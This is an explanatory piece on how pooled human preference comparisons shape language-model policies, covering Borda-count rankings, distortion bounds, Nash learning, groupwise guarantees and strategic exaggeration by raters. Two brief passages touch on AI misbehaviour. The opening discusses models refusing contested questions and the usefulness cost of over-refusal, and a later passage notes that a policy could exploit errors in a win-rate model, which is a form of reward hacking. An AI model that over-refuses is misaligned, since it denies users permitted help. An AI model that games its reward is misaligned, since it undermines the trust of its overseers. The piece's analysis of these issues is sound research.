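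For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a model answer neutrally or sometimes refuse. They acknowledge that refusing too often makes a model less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can favour one side through its framing.

Any limit excludes people who would have set it elsewhere. Some want to cause harm, but others have good reasons, such as a nurse who needs to know what dose of a drug is lethal. In content moderation, a limit overrides either people who think a comment should stay up or people who find it abusive, depending on how strict it is. One moderator in the jury study gave fewer seats to groups that might harm minorities. Three considered whether a group would recognise comments that other groups found toxic. These may be good reasons for choosing jurors, but choosing them this way partly determines the verdicts in advance.

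Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of the jury so that the people affected can challenge it. They add that the organisation using the model remains responsible for its decisions. Publishing this helps only if the disputed responses reach the raters. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, people can't choose a view that never appears among the responses they compare. If developers filter out responses before anyone rates them, the data won't show who would have objected to the filtering. Developers can avoid this by asking a varied group of people to judge the refusal rules directly and recording who disagreed.

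## What one shared policy costs the average user and the minority

Most users of a language model get the same policy, which its developer has usually trained on comparisons pooled from many raters. Even with error-free raters and unlimited comparisons, that policy may serve people worse than another one the developer could have trained. Researchers have recently begun to measure this loss with ideas from voting theory.

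### How pooled comparisons rank responses

A single Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons each response wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a proof adapted from Siththaranjan and colleagues. At the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each response equals that response's actual win rate. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that won more often has the higher reward. The proof assumes that both responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same pool.

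A response can win often without being anyone's strong preference. Imagine three equally large groups of people who read summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the group that wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the group that wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the group that slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
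| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, by a tiny margin. At a KL coefficient β of 0.001, the optimal policy would still write medium summaries almost every time if it started with equal chances of each length.

The Borda count also depends on the mix of responses in the pool. In another example from the same paper, raising a third response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The researchers looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, treating the possible answers as the responses. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These figures depend on the model of choice the researchers used to estimate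 people's rewards from their answers.

### When consistent choices hide strong preferences

The Borda count can fail with only two responses. In this example, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of users | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

B is clearly better on average, because the majority barely prefers A while the minority strongly prefers B. Whether the comparisons reveal this depends on κ, which measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities:

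| Choice consistency κ | Majority choosing A | Minority choosing A | All comparisons won by A | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 2% | 38% | B |
| 10 | 73% | Almost 0% | 44% | B |
| 50 | 99% | Almost 0% | 60% | A |

At κ = 5, people in the majority often choose B because they hardly care which response they get, and this inconsistency shows that their preference is mild. At κ = 50, they choose A nearly every time, so their mild preference looks the same as a strong one. The minority already chose B 98% of the time at κ = 5, so it can't gain much from choosing more consistently. The ranking switches at a κ of about 16.

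Greater consistency in raters' choices here reduces the average utility of the top-ranked response from 0.66 to 0.40, and the minority bears the whole loss. Developers usually want raters who choose consistently, and they are right to want this for questions with a correct answer.

### Distortion, and why some of it is unavoidable

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility a training method achieves. In the example at κ = 50, the ratio for a policy that always gives A is 0.66/0.40, or 1.65. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

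The limits on distortion assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same κ. These assumptions make one person's utility comparable with another's, which comparisons between responses can't do by themselves. Older work on voting assumed that people always chose the option they preferred, and under that assumption the Borda count had infinite distortion. Allowing people to be inconsistent makes the limits finite because their choices then give some information about how strongly they prefer an option.

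Pairwise comparisons don't carry enough information to eliminate the loss. Suppose κ = 5 and there are 100 possible responses, one of which is special. About 20% of users get a utility of 1 from the special response and 0 from each of the others. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. In comparisons between the special response and another, the first group chooses the special one 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so raters choose it 50% of the time overall. Raters also split evenly between any two ordinary responses, since everyone finds them equally good.

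The first group cares ten times as much as the second, but its choices are only about four times as far from 50%, so four mild preferences cancel one strong one. The data therefore look like coin tosses, and no method can identify the special response from them, even though its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other response.

By making the larger group's preference ever weaker and adjusting the sizes of the groups, Gölz and colleagues show that the unavoidable distortion is

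(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

This figure is 2.53 at κ = 5 and close to κ/2 when κ is large. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower figure for every population. With more comparisons per person, a method could look for patterns in each person's answers, but the limit still applies to standard training and to most voting rules that researchers consider reasonable.

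Gölz and colleagues give the example of users who pick their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time. For these users, κ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, so a method that reached the limit would always give the average user at least 43% of the achievable utility.

### Training by a game between policies

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It treats training as a game in which each of two players chooses a policy within a set KL divergence of the starting model. Each policy writes a response, and a player's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers its response minus the chance that the rater prefers the other. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching policies. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every policy the players could have chosen.

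The game requires a win rate for each pair of responses, but not a scalar reward for each response. That matters when majority preferences form a cycle, as they did over the three dinners in Kira's imaginary parliament. No set of scores can express all three majorities. If any policy is allowed, Nash learning produces one that serves each dinner a third of the time, and no other policy beats it.

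The guarantee follows from one inequality. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(κ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ κ(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and κ. A user gets utility u from the Nash policy's response and v from the response of the policy with the highest average utility. If we average both sides over users and responses, the left side can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons. The average of u must then be at least 4ℓ times the average of v, which limits the distortion to 1/(4ℓ). Substituting for ℓ gives the formula for the unavoidable loss, so no method can offer a better guarantee from one comparison per person.

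However, Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the example with A and B. At κ = 50, A wins 60% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy also gives A every time if the KL limit allows it. Its loss of 1.65 is well within the guarantee, which only limits the loss to 25 at that κ. The proof also assumes accurate win rates, but a policy could still exploit errors in a model that predicts those rates, so the result doesn't show whether Nash learning reduces reward hacking.

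### Can standard training lose exponentially more?

Without a KL limit, standard training has a distortion of at least about κ when κ is large, roughly twice the figure for Nash learning. Its distortion can't exceed the square of the Nash figure, or about 5.5 at κ = 4.6. Gölz and colleagues found that a KL limit can make the result much worse. Their proof uses three responses, and it works with numbers like these at κ = 10:

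| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 99.9% of users | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 0.1% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Comparisons with Z that the response wins | 0.06% | 0.10% | |

Suppose Z appears in the comparisons several thousand times as often as X or Y, but the starting model almost never writes Z and is equally likely to write X or Y. The KL limit keeps Z rare, so training mainly shifts probability between X and Y. Raters have compared X and Y almost entirely with Z, and Y wins slightly more of those comparisons because of one user in a thousand. Y therefore gets the higher reward, and the policy writes it nearly every time. The average user gets about a hundredth of the utility that X would provide.

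Nash learning would compare X directly with Y. X wins 73% of those comparisons, so the equilibrium policy writes X. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from standard training in such cases can grow exponentially with κ. If the two responses in each comparison aren't independent draws from the pool, the loss can be arbitrarily large at any κ.

The example requires comparison data that look nothing like the starting model's responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) The paper studies standard training with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards before developers train the policy. Let M be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. In a representative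 range of KL strengths, the distortion then grows in proportion to κ · M, apart from smaller logarithmic factors.

Raising the mismatch from tenfold to a thousandfold only triples the bound, because M is a logarithm and rises from 2.3 to 6.9. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant times κ, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. In a summary for general readers, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that standard training doesn't usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences.

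The two results are compatible, and together they imply that the choice of comparison data matters more than the choice between standard training and Nash learning. A developer who asks raters to compare the starting model's own responses can expect to avoid the exponential loss. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses has less assurance. Nash learning has the stronger guarantee because it holds with any mismatch and has an exact constant, while "up to a constant" could still hide a sizeable difference. But both papers prove limits for the worst possible population, and neither measures how much utility real users lose.

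### What an average leaves out

A policy can have a distortion of 1 and still treat a minority badly. Suppose one answer gives 90% of users a utility of 1 and the rest nothing, for an average of 0.9, while another gives everyone 0.8. A method with a distortion of 1 would choose the first and leave 10% of users with nothing. In the earlier example with A and B, the average favoured the minority only because the minority cared much more. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient, and leave fairness to later work.

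*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* defends the average by arguing that comparisons can't support most other goals. Comparisons don't determine the level of each group's rewards, and the paper proves that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of those rewards rank responses the same way whatever the levels are. This rules out taking the minimum across groups, as MaxMin-RLHF does, because the data can't determine that ranking. The proof doesn't address which goal is fair.

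Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare relative to a model that picks between two responses at random, which gives everyone a common baseline. Developers can then maximise average welfare while keeping everyone at or above a floor, such as zero. The solution is an ordinary weighted average that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor.

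The researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between language-model responses. Some did worse than they would have with random choices, both under standard training and under the policy with the highest average welfare. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter minimums lowered it more. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the loss. Whether to accept that loss is a question of fairness, which can't be settled by comparing averages.

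### A guarantee for every group

If a model has information about its users, it doesn't have to give everyone the same mixture of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group the developer lists in advance.

This would be easy if the groups didn't overlap, because the developer could run Nash learning separately for each one. But a user who is over 60, a parent and a coffee expert belongs to three groups and can receive only one response. Training a policy for every combination of 20 groups could require more than a million policies, most with hardly any data.

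The algorithm instead keeps one policy and one weight for each group. For each user, it mixes the policies of all the groups the user belongs to. After one comparison from the user, it adjusts those groups' policies towards the response the user chose. A group's weight rises if its policy would have done better than the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round of training.

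With enough comparisons, no fixed policy beats the result on average within any listed group. The distortion limit of about κ/2 therefore applies to each group, relative to the best single policy for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group with 2% of users needs a total sample about ten times as large as a group with 20%.

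Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used six overlapping groups, including one for everybody and others based on age, gender and coffee expertise. A second test used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", rated by Claude Haiku 4.5 while it played 16 different personas. The table shows the distortion for whichever group fared worst:

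| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The new algorithm without separate groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training, with every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| The new algorithm with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee example, training one policy for everyone was worse for the worst-off group than serving coffees at random. It raised average utility across the population but lowered it in several groups. Using group membership removed most of that harm. The untrained policy did poorly in the second test partly because it gave one of two factually wrong answers a third of the time.

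These tests were small and didn't involve training a language model. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing a response. The researchers simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, and chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data. In the main test, the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes κ infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. The results were similar at κ = 4, where the worst-group distortion was 1.09 for the new algorithm and 1.27 for Nash learning.

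The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list. A minority missing from the list can still do badly inside a larger group that does well on average. The model needs data on which groups each user belongs to.

### What developers need to know about raters

Anonymous comparisons can't always identify the response with the highest average reward, so *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* examines how much information about the raters would help. The smallest useful step is to record which pairs of comparisons came from the same rater.

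In the example with A and B at κ = 50, A wins 60% of all comparisons. If every user chose A at random 60% of the time, the same person would choose it twice in a row 36% of the time. The actual figure is about 59%, because people who choose A once nearly always choose it again. A developer can use the gap between these figures to estimate how much preferences vary between people. The researchers use that estimate to correct direct preference optimisation. The correction is approximate because a measure of variation doesn't fully describe how preferences differ.

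A developer who knows all the types of user could ask one person of each type to judge every pair. For each type, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(d), where d is that type's reward for A minus its reward for B. Multiplying the odds for all the types gives

P(everyone chooses A) / P(everyone chooses B) = exp(sum of all the types' d)

The unanimous comparisons therefore show which response has the higher total reward, taking into account how strongly each type feels. If the two groups in the example were equally large and κ were 50, d would be 5 for the first group and −40 for the second. The sum would be −35, so the unanimous verdicts would correctly favour B.

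Unanimous verdicts are rare when people disagree. The first group chooses B less than 1% of the time, so the developer would have to discard more than 99% of the comparisons. The paper considers a broad class of methods that train the policy directly. It proves that, with more than three types of user, any such method that is sure to find the best policy with enough data must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

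Developers can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons. To do this, they must first identify the types and have enough data and computing power for several models.

### Incentives to exaggerate

Once developers take account of how strongly people feel, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a developer asks the users in the example for their utilities and picks the response with the higher average. If everyone is honest, B wins by 0.66 to 0.40. The majority can make A win by 0.64 to 0.36 if they claim that A is worth 1 to them and B is worth 0. If the minority exaggerates too, the averages become 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, which matches a simple vote and no longer reflects how strongly people feel.

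Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which nobody can gain by lying. One such rule is to pick a person at random and give the answer that person prefers. A person's report matters only if they are picked, and then reporting honestly gets them the answer they want. In the example, this gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average utility of 0.50, which is better than always giving A but worse than always giving B. Sampling from a pairwise-calibrated set of policies would produce the same split.

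Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model whose answers vary at random can match the draw's expected effect on every person, at least approximately, so developers don't need to store everyone's preferences and hold a draw for each question. Standard training on pooled comparisons comes close if raters choose consistently, each rater has the same influence on every question, and the training questions resemble those that users ask. This applies only to a model that gives answers in the same proportions as the raters, like the policy in the 60/40 example at β = 1.

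A random draw ignores how much is at stake for each person, which is a serious weakness. If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that would badly harm the hundredth, the draw still selects it 99% of the time. When utilities have no upper limit, as in this analysis, the draw's worst-case distortion is also unlimited. When there are only two answers, a vote on each question also removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it fails in the same kind of case.

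Such extreme cases didn't appear in the four sets of human choices that the researchers examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The random draw lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which considerations should count in someone's favour but differed over how much. The estimates assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of chosen features, only 15 of them for the language-model responses, so they could miss a strong objection to something outside those features.

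The analysis also doesn't show how often people would lie. Paid raters who never use the finished model have little to gain from lying. Users whose feedback changes the model they rely on have more reason to exaggerate, and an organised group could exaggerate together. A developer who gives extra weight to strong preferences would therefore need more than people's own reports of how strongly they feel, such as evidence of how much time or money they will give up to get the answer they want.
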